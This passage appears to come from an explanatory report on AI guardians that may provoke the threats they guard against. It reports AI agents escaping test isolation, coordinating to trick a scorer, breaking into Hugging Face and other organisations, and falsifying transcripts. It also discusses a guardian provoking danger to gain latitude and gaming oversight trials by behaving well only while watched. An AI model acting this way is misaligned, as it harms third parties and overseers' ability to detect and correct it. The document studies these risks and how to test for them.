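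But the permission rule can give a guardian a motive even if it never becomes greedy, because it could want more latitude for the job it already has. Goertzel's design requires the AI Nanny to stop any technology that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, so it would have a reason to protect its power even without competitors.

A better argument against provocation is that it conflicts with the guardian's job. If a guardian wants fewer catastrophes, raising the risk from 5% to 20% makes sense only if it expects the 15 extra units of latitude to prevent more harm than the 15 extra percentage points of risk cause. It might expect this if it believed its overseers were ignoring a much larger danger, but in most cases a sincere guardian would have no reason to provoke anyone. The motive is much stronger if the guardian's training rewarded it for the number of threats it stopped,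 or for anything else that latitude helps it achieve.

A guardian might also consider the risk of getting caught. In the illustration, it has 5 units of latitude if it behaves honestly and 20 if it provokes danger without being found out. If it lost only that month's latitude when caught, provoking danger would be worthwhile unless the chance of exposure was above 75%. But an overseer who discovered the provocation would probably shut the guardian down for good, so even a much smaller chance might deter it.

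Krueger's experiments partly support the optimistic view, since ordinary training almost always kept the incentive hidden. But those programs learned only from immediate results. An AI agent that learns to complete long tasks must also learn from later ones, and Krueger and colleagues note that reinforcement learning usually encourages programs to change their surroundings to get more reward. A guardian that had to plan ahead would therefore lose some of the protection that short-sighted training gave those programs.

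Developers might also notice bad behaviour and correct it before it did much harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* says this is often possible with fairly simple systems, but warns that such problems can go unnoticed in larger ones. An office manager would soon see a robot knocking over plants, but it would be much harder to see that a guardian's warnings had frightened a rival state into arming. Even a well-trained guardian that wanted peace could cause this by mistake.

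## Have measures against AI dangers already produced such dangers?

People who guard against dangerous AI can accidentally add to the danger. They publish warnings about how AI systems might misbehave, and developers later train new systems on those warnings. They also test whether AI systems can carry out attacks, and a system under test may attack something real. In 2026 researchers measured the effect of such warnings on small models, and safety tests at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic led to break-ins at other organisations.

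### Training models on stories about bad AI

A language model first learns to predict text, mostly from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. If much of that text describes AI systems deceiving people and seizing power, a model that is told it is an AI may behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what developers intended. Warnings about such behaviour would then be performative predictions, which influence the outcomes they predict.

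In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models from scratch and changing only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. One version was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the total. For other versions, they added invented documents to the ordinary text, showing AI systems that faced a choice and behaved badly in some versions and well in others. These documents imitated formats such as research papers, news stories and science fiction.

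The researchers then asked each model 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered a good action and a harmful one, such as secretly designing a successor to share the model's own goals instead of its developers'. Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and other popular material on AI safety, and the invented documents covered their situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they showed whether the effect spread to new situations.

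The table shows how often each version chose the harmful action.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Most AI text removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Bad behaviour added only in the last 9% | 67% | 60% | 45% |
| Bad behaviour added only in the last 1% | 74% | 68% | 46% |
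| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |

The rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence. A model that guessed would choose the harmful action half the time, so the added documents only moved this one from slightly below chance to about chance. The researchers also trained each version only once, and two training runs can differ by a few points from random variation. The late additions are stronger evidence because they pushed the models well above chance, even on the textbook questions, with about a tenth as much added text.

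### How much later training removed

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Tice and colleagues gave every version the same training of this kind, using about 2 million example conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the version trained on text about bad AI throughout pretraining chose the harmful action 27% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary version. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. But the versions given such text late in training stayed about ten percentage points above the ordinary one.

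Later training may hide some of the effect without removing it. According to an earlier summary of *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their previous rates of misbehaviour. But the safety examples in the later training dealt mostly with harmful requests from users. Training directly against deception and power-seeking might remove more of the effect.

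OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a test of the same invented documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. The researchers trained one version on 230,000 documents about good AI, another on the same number about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller and tended to fade during the reasoning training. In more realistic tests, where the models chatted or carried out tasks, the versions trained on good and bad documents did not differ consistently.

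### Should researchers stop publishing warnings?

Anthropic has made a stronger claim about one of its commercial models, Claude Opus 4, which sometimes attempted blackmail in tests with invented scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returned to this behaviour a year later. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now thinks the main cause was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

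OpenAI's experiment included a blackmail test, and the result only partly fits this explanation. The version trained on documents about bad AI did worse than the version trained on documents about good AI, but both did better than the version trained on neither. If stories about evil AI simply caused blackmail, adding more of them should have made it worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the model focus more on alignment. OpenAI used a different model and different text from Anthropic, so the result doesn't refute Anthropic's account.

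Neither experiment isolated the effect of warnings. The invented documents described an AI choosing the harmful action and its reasons, whereas a typical warning also explains why the behaviour is wrong and how to prevent it. Removing AI text from pretraining reduced harmful choices by 14 points, but also removed friendly and neutral mentions of AI, so it is unclear how much of the reduction came from removing warnings.

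Tice and colleagues added roughly 7.4 million documents, written to match the test questions, to move the figure from 45% to 51%. A single article would be negligible by comparison, but a large literature repeating the same scenarios might not be.

Even if warnings do some harm, withholding them looks like a poor remedy. Adding examples of good behaviour reduced harmful choices to 9% without removing any warnings, and lowered scores on tests of general ability by only 2 to 4 points on average. In a LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, a member of the team said they did not expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. Without it, models would understand AI much less well, which could make them worse at helping with alignment research. The experiments also measured only the danger that text about AI might create, not the danger that warnings remove by leading developers to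 fix problems.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Before releasing a model, developers often test how well it can find and exploit weaknesses in software, to decide what safeguards it needs. In July 2026 OpenAI was running such tests on AI agents, models that can take actions with software tools. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and offline. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents instead found ways to communicate with each other and reach the internet, and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

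Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' behaviour from inside OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the agents that came across the messages during the attack quickly joined it, although some refused.

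The investigators think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not solve. They gained nothing by it. OpenAI says the scorer did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

The design of the test made the break-in more likely. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from that group. The agents rarely gave up, and the test gave them no good way to stop. OpenAI had also left off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

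OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this is weak evidence that they would catch a new kind of misbehaviour.

### Three organisations in 141,006 test runs

OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Across six of these runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

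In the tests, Claude's task was to break into the computers of a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was also told that everything was a simulation with no internet access. But Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that provided the test environment, had misunderstood each other, and Claude did have internet access.

The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

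| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into one company in four separate runs | Recognised in all four that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful code online, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

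The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated cases.

The number of known break-ins by Claude rose from none to three within two days of the start of the search, although the earliest had happened in April. This increase is a detection effect, and a reader who saw only the announcement dates could wrongly conclude that AI systems had suddenly become more dangerous in July. By the end of the month Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

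### What would have happened without the tests?

None of these break-ins would have happened without the tests, so all of them were induced threats. It is harder to determine how much of the danger behind them existed before the tests.

Anthropic's test supplied almost all the conditions for what Claude did: an instruction to attack, a false assurance that no real target was within reach, and an open connection. The FBI's informant similarly supplied James Cromitie with a plan and fake bombs. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, and says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked these actions. But Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised a real company's systems, which the test had not told it to do. The model seems to have had that tendency already, even if it took an instruction to attack to bring it out.

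The behaviour at OpenAI began before the July tests. Agents left messages for each other during training in May, and one agent reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also found that one of the model's training runs had rewarded similar cheating, which may have strengthened the behaviour.

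If OpenAI had cancelled the July tests, Hugging Face would have escaped this attack, but OpenAI would still have had a model inclined to break out of its restrictions. That model might have caused a different break-in during later training. The tests therefore caused only part of the danger. The rest came from training the model, which was not a protective measure. Compared with a world in which OpenAI never trained the model, the company created nearly all of the danger, although another developer might have built something similar.

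The independent evidence is weakest on this point. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and spent six days at its offices, but they looked mainly at 7 to 13 July, and the earlier events in training were outside their scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI set this limit. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it took out nothing important to their conclusions. The claim that the behaviour began in May therefore rests on OpenAI's own account. The claim is more believable because it embarrasses the company, but nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed it.

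Future investigators may also have worse records. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR is calling for outsiders to investigate the causes of such incidents, including whether particular kinds of training led to them.

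### Did the testers gain or lose latitude?

The break-ins fit this pattern only if they give the people responsible more freedom to act. At first they had the opposite effect. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. OpenAI locked away the research model and paused some of the training for models it planned to release. On 26 August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. OpenAI also began to require monitoring whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

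Some people at OpenAI gained from the incident. The company moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and promised much more computing power for monitoring. If the teams that run dangerous tests share in those resources, a test that goes wrong could leave them better off. But the break-in also brought delays, extra work and public criticism, so causing it deliberately would have been a poor way to seek a bigger budget.

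Both companies chose these limits themselves and can decide when to resume the paused work, so a few weeks of restraint are weak evidence about the longer run. A developer might still gain later, for instance by citing the break-ins to win a government contract or to argue for rules that suit it. As with the FBI's stings, showing such a gain would require separate evidence.

### A warning in time, or evidence the developers made themselves?

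OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. On this reading, the tests revealed a real danger while the damage was still small. The best support for this is that Anthropic's break-ins had gone unnoticed for up to three months until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. But the tests did not raise the alarm at OpenAI. Hugging Face reported the activity publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July, after a security alert. The signs in May would have given the same warning with much less damage.

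A sceptic could say that the developers produced the evidence for their own claims about danger. They had warned that AI agents might attack real systems, then gave agents hacking tasks without the usual safeguards. OpenAI now cites the result as a reason for the whole industry to act. Anthropic comes closest to the sceptic's reading, but only about its own case, which it describes as nearer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Neither company's account suggests that anyone wanted a break-in. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler takes a middle position in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, saying that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk is no longer hypothetical.

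The two readings are about different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. The break-ins prove that current agents can get into real companies' systems without a person choosing those targets, even though the testers set up the conditions. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. If OpenAI's hundredfold figure is right, conditions that led to 100 break-ins in tests might lead to fewer than one with ChatGPT's usual protections.

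That figure is reassuring only about products with such protections. OpenAI expects other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, and anyone running an open-source model can leave the safeguards off, as the testers did.

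## How can an experiment show that a guardian causes the threats it reports?

An overseer can test whether a guardian's warnings cause harm by randomly choosing which ones are acted on. The natural experiments in Vietnam and Pakistan depended on a rounding rule and the wind, respectively. Someone who controls the guardian can randomize deliberately, and can be far more certain that the warnings acted on don't differ in some other way from the rest.

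Doctors have exposed dangerous protective measures in this way. In a trial called CAST, they gave drugs to heart attack survivors who still had frequent extra heartbeats, hoping that suppressing those beats would prevent deaths. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of the drugs, they randomly assigned 755 patients to a drug and 743 to a placebo. They stopped the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die from a disturbed heart rhythm. Without the placebo group, doctors could have blamed those deaths on the disease.

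### Why flagged places look worse anyway

Suppose attacks follow in 20% of the neighbourhoods where a guardian issues a warning and in 2% of those where it doesn't. Three very different guardians could produce these figures:

| What the warnings do | Attacks in flagged places | Attacks in the same places without warnings | Attacks in other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 20% | 2% |
| Prevent attacks | 20% | 30% | 2% |
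| Provoke attacks | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The overseer can't see the third column, and comparing the other two mostly measures how well the guardian picks dangerous places. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, point out that developers build classifiers to sort cases into groups that differ as much as possible. The better the guardian is at forecasting, the more this comparison can make it seem to cause the threats it reports.

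Suppose the overseer tosses a coin for each warning and acts on it only if the coin lands heads. The places in the two groups will be similar on average, even in ways nobody has thought to measure. If attacks then differ between the groups by more than chance can explain, acting on the warnings caused the difference.

### Silent alarms in six hospitals

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of this kind on real warnings. Software at six American hospitals searched patients' blood tests for signs of sudden kidney damage. For about half of the 6,030 patients it found, a pop-up warned staff whenever they opened the patient's record. For the others, the software recorded an alert that nobody treating the patient saw.

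The warnings made no overall difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with visible alerts had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney damage, compared with 20.9% of those with silent alerts. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with visible alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those with silent alerts.

The deaths are a reason to worry about alerts at such hospitals, but they don't prove that the alerts killed anyone. Wilson and colleagues had planned to examine each hospital, but they decided to compare teaching and non-teaching hospitals only after seeing the results. Dividing patients in enough ways will eventually produce an alarming gap by chance. Staff who saw alerts ordered somewhat more tests and intravenous fluids, but these changes did not seem to explain the deaths. In *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, Chen, Lee and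 colleagues (2024) later combined 13 studies of 41,837 patients. They found no link between alerts and lower mortality, although kidney damage worsened less often with alerts.

### Assigning predictions at random

Gower-Winter and Krempl turned the idea into a general test for performative predictions, called Outcome Performativity A/B Detection (OPAB). It works as follows:

1. For each case, toss a fair coin to choose a prediction of 0 or 1, whatever the case looks like.
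2. Act on the prediction as if it were genuine, and record whether the event happens.
3. Compare how often the event happened in the two groups, usually with a chi-squared test.
4. Report an effect if a gap at least that large would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time.

OPAB needs no trained model, so a developer can use it before deploying anything. But it requires false warnings, including to half of the safest neighbourhoods. If a guardian already exists, an overseer can avoid this by randomising only the warnings that the guardian would have issued, as the hospitals did.

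Almost all the effects in the tests of OPAB were simulated. Gower-Winter and Krempl took six ordinary datasets, including breast cancer diagnoses, Titanic passengers and Kickstarter projects, and wrote rules that changed a case's outcome according to its prediction. One set of rules changed outcomes only when the prediction was wrong. They let OPAB use 10% of each dataset, which was about 57 breast cancer cases but nearly 11,000 Kickstarter projects. OPAB found most of the effects when the groups were large, but missed many of the weaker effects when the groups were small.

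Gower-Winter and Krempl also compared OPAB with an earlier method, which tracks changes in the share of true cases a model catches once the model is in use. The earlier method was less consistent, even with all the data. But they had to rebuild it from a written description, so they may not have tested it at its best.

The only real data came from a fashion website that had placed recommended clothes on the page at random. Gower-Winter and Krempl treated the position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, position seemed to affect clicks in the men's section but not in the women's. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes to see how often OPAB would report an effect.

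| Recommendations in the sample | Men's section | Women's section |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 4.2% |
| 10,000 | 9.4% | 4.2% |
| 100,000 | 52.3% | 1.6% |

If position made no difference in the women's section, the right-hand column shows the false alarm rate, which stayed below the intended 5%. But the only evidence that position made no difference there is the same test run on all the data. The men's column shows that a small effect on a rare event is hard to detect. When Gower-Winter and Krempl discarded most of the recommendations without clicks, so that clicks made up half the data, the detection rate at 1,000 recommendations rose from 5% to 23.4%. An overseer would have to wait for more attacks before it could balance its data in the same way.

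### How many warnings a trial needs

Let a be the chance of harm without a warning and b the chance with one. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as:

N = 3.841 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

The number 3.841 is the chi-squared value needed for significance at the 5% level. If harm follows in 2% of cases without a warning and 3% with one, N is about 1,870. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.2%, N is about 11,500, even though the warning now doubles the risk instead of raising it by half. N grows quickly as the gap between the two rates shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of that gap.

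Gower-Winter and Krempl describe N as the minimum needed to detect an effect reliably, but it offers only roughly even odds. Their proof finds the group size at which a typical result would score exactly 3.841. Actual results vary around the typical one, so about half of all trials this size would fall short, even though the warnings were causing harm. Standard calculations give the sizes needed for better odds:

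| Harm without and with a warning | About 50% chance of detection | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% and 3% | 1,870 per group | 3,830 | 5,120 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 11,500 per group | 23,500 | 31,500 |

Wilson and colleagues planned for 90%. An overseer who used the formula without adjusting it could run an expensive trial, find no effect, and wrongly conclude that the guardian does not cause the threats it reports.

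The formula also shows which effects a trial is too small to find. Gower-Winter and Krempl call this range the region of indistinguishability. If an overseer can test 1,000 cases per group and harm follows in 2% of cases without a warning, any rate between about 0.9% and 3.4% with a warning falls inside the region. A guardian could therefore raise the rate of harm by two-thirds and still have a better than even chance of passing. A report that finds no effect should always state how small an effect the trial could have found.

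OPAB can miss even a large effect if it goes in opposite directions in different places. If warnings prevent ten attacks in the cities and provoke ten in the countryside, the total number of attacks doesn't change. Gower-Winter and Krempl accept that OPAB can show that predictions affect outcomes but can't rule out an effect. The overseer can test cities and countryside separately, but should choose the groups beforehand and include enough cases in each.

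### Swapping predictions back and forth

A prediction can also change which cases appear later. If a bank approves one kind of applicant, more people like that may apply. OPAB compares only the outcomes of the cases it assigns, so it could miss this effect.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposed CheckerBoard detection for this problem. The method groups incoming cases by one feature, such as where an applicant lives, and gives everyone in a group the same prediction. In the simplest version, it approves all applicants in the north and refuses all those in the south. After a fixed number of cases, usually 1,000, it swaps the two groups' predictions.

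The method compares the first and last 100 cases in each period to measure how the mix of cases within each group has changed, separately for cases that got the right prediction and cases that got the wrong one. If predictions have no influence, the two sets of changes should look similar. If approval attracts more good applicants, their share will grow in the north while the north is being approved and in the south after the swap. A recession would be unlikely to produce this pattern, because its effects would have to switch between regions on the same schedule.

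Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the method on simulated streams of 100,000 cases, with 50 runs for each setting. Each cluster of similar cases had a weight that determined how often its members appeared. The weights started as random numbers between 0 and 1, and the simulation changed a cluster's weight by a fixed amount every time the checkerboard made the prediction that drove the feedback. The table shows how often the method reported an effect in two versions of the test.

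| Change in weight | Predictions make similar cases rarer | Predictions affect only one of two types of case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

The top row contains only false alarms. Their rate ranged from 0% to 20% across all the experiments, which Gower-Winter and colleagues consider low. But the researchers had set the test's threshold at 1%, so rates of 10% or 20% suggest that it doesn't work quite as intended. One positive result is therefore not enough for an overseer to condemn a guardian.

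CheckerBoard still worked well when the data changed suddenly for other reasons, unless those changes came more often than the swaps. Ordinary software for detecting changes in data can't determine whether predictions caused them. One common program, which detects rising errors, missed the feedback in every test because a self-fulfilling prediction can make a model more accurate.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The method detected nearly all of it in data on drinking water and loans, except at the weakest setting. It detected none in credit card data, where only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent, and attacks are often that rare. The method has not yet been tested on feedback that arose in the real world.

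The experiment also works poorly if the usual model still handles many of the cases. In one test, detection fell from 100% to 58% when a simple model that produced its own feedback handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. The model quickly pushed the simulated world into a stable state, leaving little further change to detect. An overseer should therefore test a guardian early, before its forecasts and the danger come to match.

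### A trial for a guardian

Suppose a guardian forecasts violence in a country with tens of thousands of neighbourhoods, and recommends armed patrols where the risk is high. The overseer suspects that patrols provoke violence in some places. Each month the guardian recommends patrols in 320 new borderline cases, where the forecast is only just high enough to justify one.

The overseer should randomise those 320 cases and send patrols to all the more dangerous places as usual. The guardian first submits its forecast and recommendation, and the overseer stores both where the guardian can't change them. A separate program then randomly decides whether the patrol goes out. The guardian should not know where the borderline range ends, or it could raise its forecasts slightly to keep its patrols out of the trial. A sudden cluster of forecasts just above the range would be a warning sign that it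 is doing this.

The program should group neighbourhoods with similar histories of violence before drawing lots. For example, in *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) sorted 20 police districts into five sets of four, using crime, income and race. Within each set, they randomly assigned one district to have no access to the forecasts, one to receive a briefing for officers, one a dedicated marked car and one an unmarked car. Without this grouping, most of the violent districts could have ended up in the same condition by chance.

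If patrols raise the chance of serious violence from 2% to 3%, the trial needs about 3,830 neighbourhoods in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At 320 new neighbourhoods a month, enrolment would take 24 months. A one-year trial would have little more than a 50% chance of detecting the increase. The overseer should follow every neighbourhood for a fixed period, such as three months, after its case enters the trial.

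The main outcome could be whether a hospital treats anyone from the neighbourhood for a violent injury during those three months. Hospitals record injuries whether or not a patrol was there, and their staff don't have to be told which group each place is in. Police records would be a poor choice because of the detection effect. The Philadelphia experiment had this weakness because it used police crime figures.

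The overseer should still collect the guardian's own reports. If patrolled places have more reported threats than unpatrolled places but no more injuries, the guardian is probably either finding more of the threats that already existed or exaggerating.

The overseer should count every neighbourhood in the group it was randomly assigned to, even if a patrol car broke down and never arrived. If the overseer dropped such cases, the two groups might no longer be alike, because cars may be more likely to be missing when an area is busy.

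Suppose the trial ends with injuries in 115 of 3,840 patrolled neighbourhoods and 77 of 3,840 others. If patrols had no effect, fewer than 1 in 100 trials would show a gap this large. The patrols have harmed about 38 more neighbourhoods than they have protected. The trial measures c − r from the earlier model of the loop, the threats created minus those removed. It can't separate the two, since the patrols might have caused 38 cases and prevented none, or caused 100 and prevented 62. But the difference is enough to decide whether borderline neighbourhoods should get more patrols or fewer.

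### Is it right to withhold protection?

If the overseer's suspicion is wrong and patrols reduce the risk from 3% to 2%, the same trial will leave about 38 more neighbourhoods with injuries than patrolling all of them would. This is a serious objection, and a randomised trial is hard to justify when there is already good evidence that the protection works.

The objection to withholding protection is weaker when nobody knows whether the protection helps. In CAST, for example, patients who went without the drugs fared better than those who took them. The objection is weaker still when there are too few patrols for everyone, because assigning them by lottery leaves no more people unprotected than any other method would.

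The overseer can also withhold only the information. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes a field experiment in which a judge received risk scores for randomly selected defendants and decided the other cases without them. Local police could similarly remain free to patrol a neighbourhood on their own judgement, though this would make the two groups more alike and any effect harder to detect.

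Keeping the untreated group small limits the cost. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies how many people a hospital should leave without interventions guided by a risk score so that it can update the score without bias. The paper proves that total costs need to grow only with the two-thirds power of the population. A population 1,000 times as large would cost about 100 times as much, or about a tenth as much per person.

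An independent board should be able to stop the trial. The board for Wilson and colleagues' trial checked the results halfway and would have recommended stopping if it had found strong evidence of harm. But it looked at all six hospitals together, so its main check was poorly suited to finding harm at only two of them. The ethics committees had waived the requirement for patients' consent, partly because the alerts seemed unlikely to affect anyone's welfare. Overseers of a guardian should check each region separately and should not assume that warnings are harmless.

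Randomising only borderline cases reduces the risk, but the results may not apply to the most dangerous places. According to the review, doctors wrongly applied CAST's findings to people with quite different heart conditions. If patrols do harm in borderline cases, the overseer could next randomise slightly more dangerous ones.

### Rare disasters and slow reactions

A trial can rarely measure catastrophes directly, because they are rare and some could happen only once. If the risk rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the formula requires about 115,000 cases per group for an even chance of detecting the increase.

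Even ordinary violence can be too rare for an experiment to detect a guardian's effect on it. In the Philadelphia experiment's three-month test on violent crime, the areas that the software picked in the five comparison districts had only 24 violent crimes in total. Expected violent crime was 56% higher where officers had received briefings, and in the property crime test, expected property crime was 31% lower where marked cars patrolled. Neither difference was statistically significant. The estimated chance of at least one violent crime in a week was about 25% in the comparison districts and 35% in the briefed ones. By the sample-size formula, a 50% chance of detecting that gap requires about 160 district-weeks per group, and the experiment had 70. It would have needed more than 160 because weeks in the same district tend to resemble each other.

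The overseer can record warning signs instead of attacks, such as threats, weapons purchases or fights with patrols. If the share of cases with these signs rises from 10% to 15%, an experiment with about 340 cases per group has an even chance of detecting the increase. But a patrol could provoke angry threats without making an attack more likely, so the overseer also needs evidence that the signs usually come before attacks.

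People may also take years to react. A teenager humiliated by a patrol might join a gang long after the trial has ended. Researchers can keep the list of who was in which group and follow up later. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality*, did this 72 years after a randomised crime prevention programme for 506 boys. Earlier studies had found that the programme did harm, but they found no important difference in deaths between the two groups. Effects can therefore fade as well as appear late, and an overseer may have to decide about the guardian before either happens.

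### When everyone feels the effects

Random assignment works best if treating one place doesn't affect another. Suppose a patrol in one neighbourhood angers a gang, which then attacks that neighbourhood and the unpatrolled one next door equally often. The patrol has caused both sets of attacks, but a trial comparing the two neighbourhoods will show no difference.

In cities, it is hard to prevent patrols on one street from affecting others. *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference* (2024) reanalyses an experiment in Bogotá that randomly assigned more police time to 756 of 1,919 dangerous streets for eight months. Many of these streets were close together, so the experiment might have affected every street in the city. A similar trial in Medellín added patrols to 384 of 967 such streets for six months, and *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (2026)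 reanalyses it with methods designed for places that may affect one another. Both trials show that police can randomise hundreds of patrols, but simply comparing streets with and without the extra patrols may not be enough to measure their effect.

The overseer could randomise whole towns with empty land between them, and compare unpatrolled places near a patrol with those far from one. Randomising towns leaves far fewer units, so the trial will detect only larger effects. People can also carry effects between groups. Wilson and colleagues worried that doctors who saw alerts for some patients would learn to spot kidney damage in others. They enlarged their trial by 20%, but admitted that this would not remove the bias.

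An arms race between two states may have no separate units to randomise, but the overseer can randomise time periods instead. Suppose a guardian patrols a border in five of ten months, chosen by lot. There are 252 ways to choose the five months, so if patrols had no effect, the chance that all five patrol months would have more incidents than any other month is 1 in 252. This method works only if the rival's reaction to patrols ends before the next change, and a rival state that orders tanks during a month with patrols won't cancel them when the patrols stop a month later.

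For larger decisions, the remaining option is to run an AI guardian thousands of times in a simulated world, with and without its powers, where nobody gets hurt. But the developers must decide how angry the simulated people become after a patrol, which is usually what the overseer wanted to find out. A simulation can show that a guardian is willing to provoke people, but it is much weaker evidence of how real people would respond.

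### A guardian that knows about the trial

An AI guardian might behave well during a trial and go back to provoking people afterwards. Randomly assigning each case to a group after the guardian has committed to its recommendation helps with part of this problem, because until then the guardian doesn't know which group the case will be in and so can't treat the two groups differently.

The guardian could still be more careful everywhere for two years. The overseer could make this less attractive by continuing to withhold a small, random share of borderline patrols for as long as the guardian has its powers. At a rate of one in ten, 32 of the 320 cases each month would go without a patrol. It would take much longer to get a clear answer from this smaller group, but the guardian could never be sure that nobody was checking.

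Simulations are more vulnerable, because a capable model may notice that its world is artificial. It can also mistake real computers for simulated ones, as Claude Mythos 5 did. A guardian in a simulation might behave well only because it thinks someone is watching, or badly only because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

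## How can the cause be found when no experiment is possible?

An overseer often has to judge a guardian by what it has already done, when it is too late to assign its actions at random. Sometimes chance provides a natural experiment, like the wind in Pakistan or the rounding rule in Vietnam. Otherwise, the overseer can use four main kinds of evidence: how the guardian's record compares with its peers' records, whether threats tend to follow its interventions, who started each threat, and other people's records.

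Some of the best-documented cases come from hospitals. Nurses protect patients, but a nurse can also cause emergencies. Investigators have failed to identify nurses who killed patients, and have also blamed nurses for murders that never happened.

### A nurse who caused emergencies

Niels Högel worked as a nurse in northern Germany, at a hospital in Oldenburg from 1999 to 2002 and then at one in nearby Delmenhorst until 2005. He put patients into cardiac arrest because he enjoyed resuscitating them. In 2019 a court convicted him of 85 murders, according to Euronews' *German nurse sentenced to life for murdering 85 patients* (2019). The emergencies were induced threats, and colleagues who ran to help found patients who really were dying.

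Deaths at Delmenhorst rose enough to be a clear warning sign. DW's *Serial killer convicted* (2015) reports that the death rate in intensive care almost doubled while Högel worked there. At Oldenburg, by contrast, the hospital's managing director, Tenzer (2014), said in *Stellungnahme* that the death rate on Högel's ward had stayed within its usual range, even though an outside expert had just found 12 deaths there that pointed to interference.

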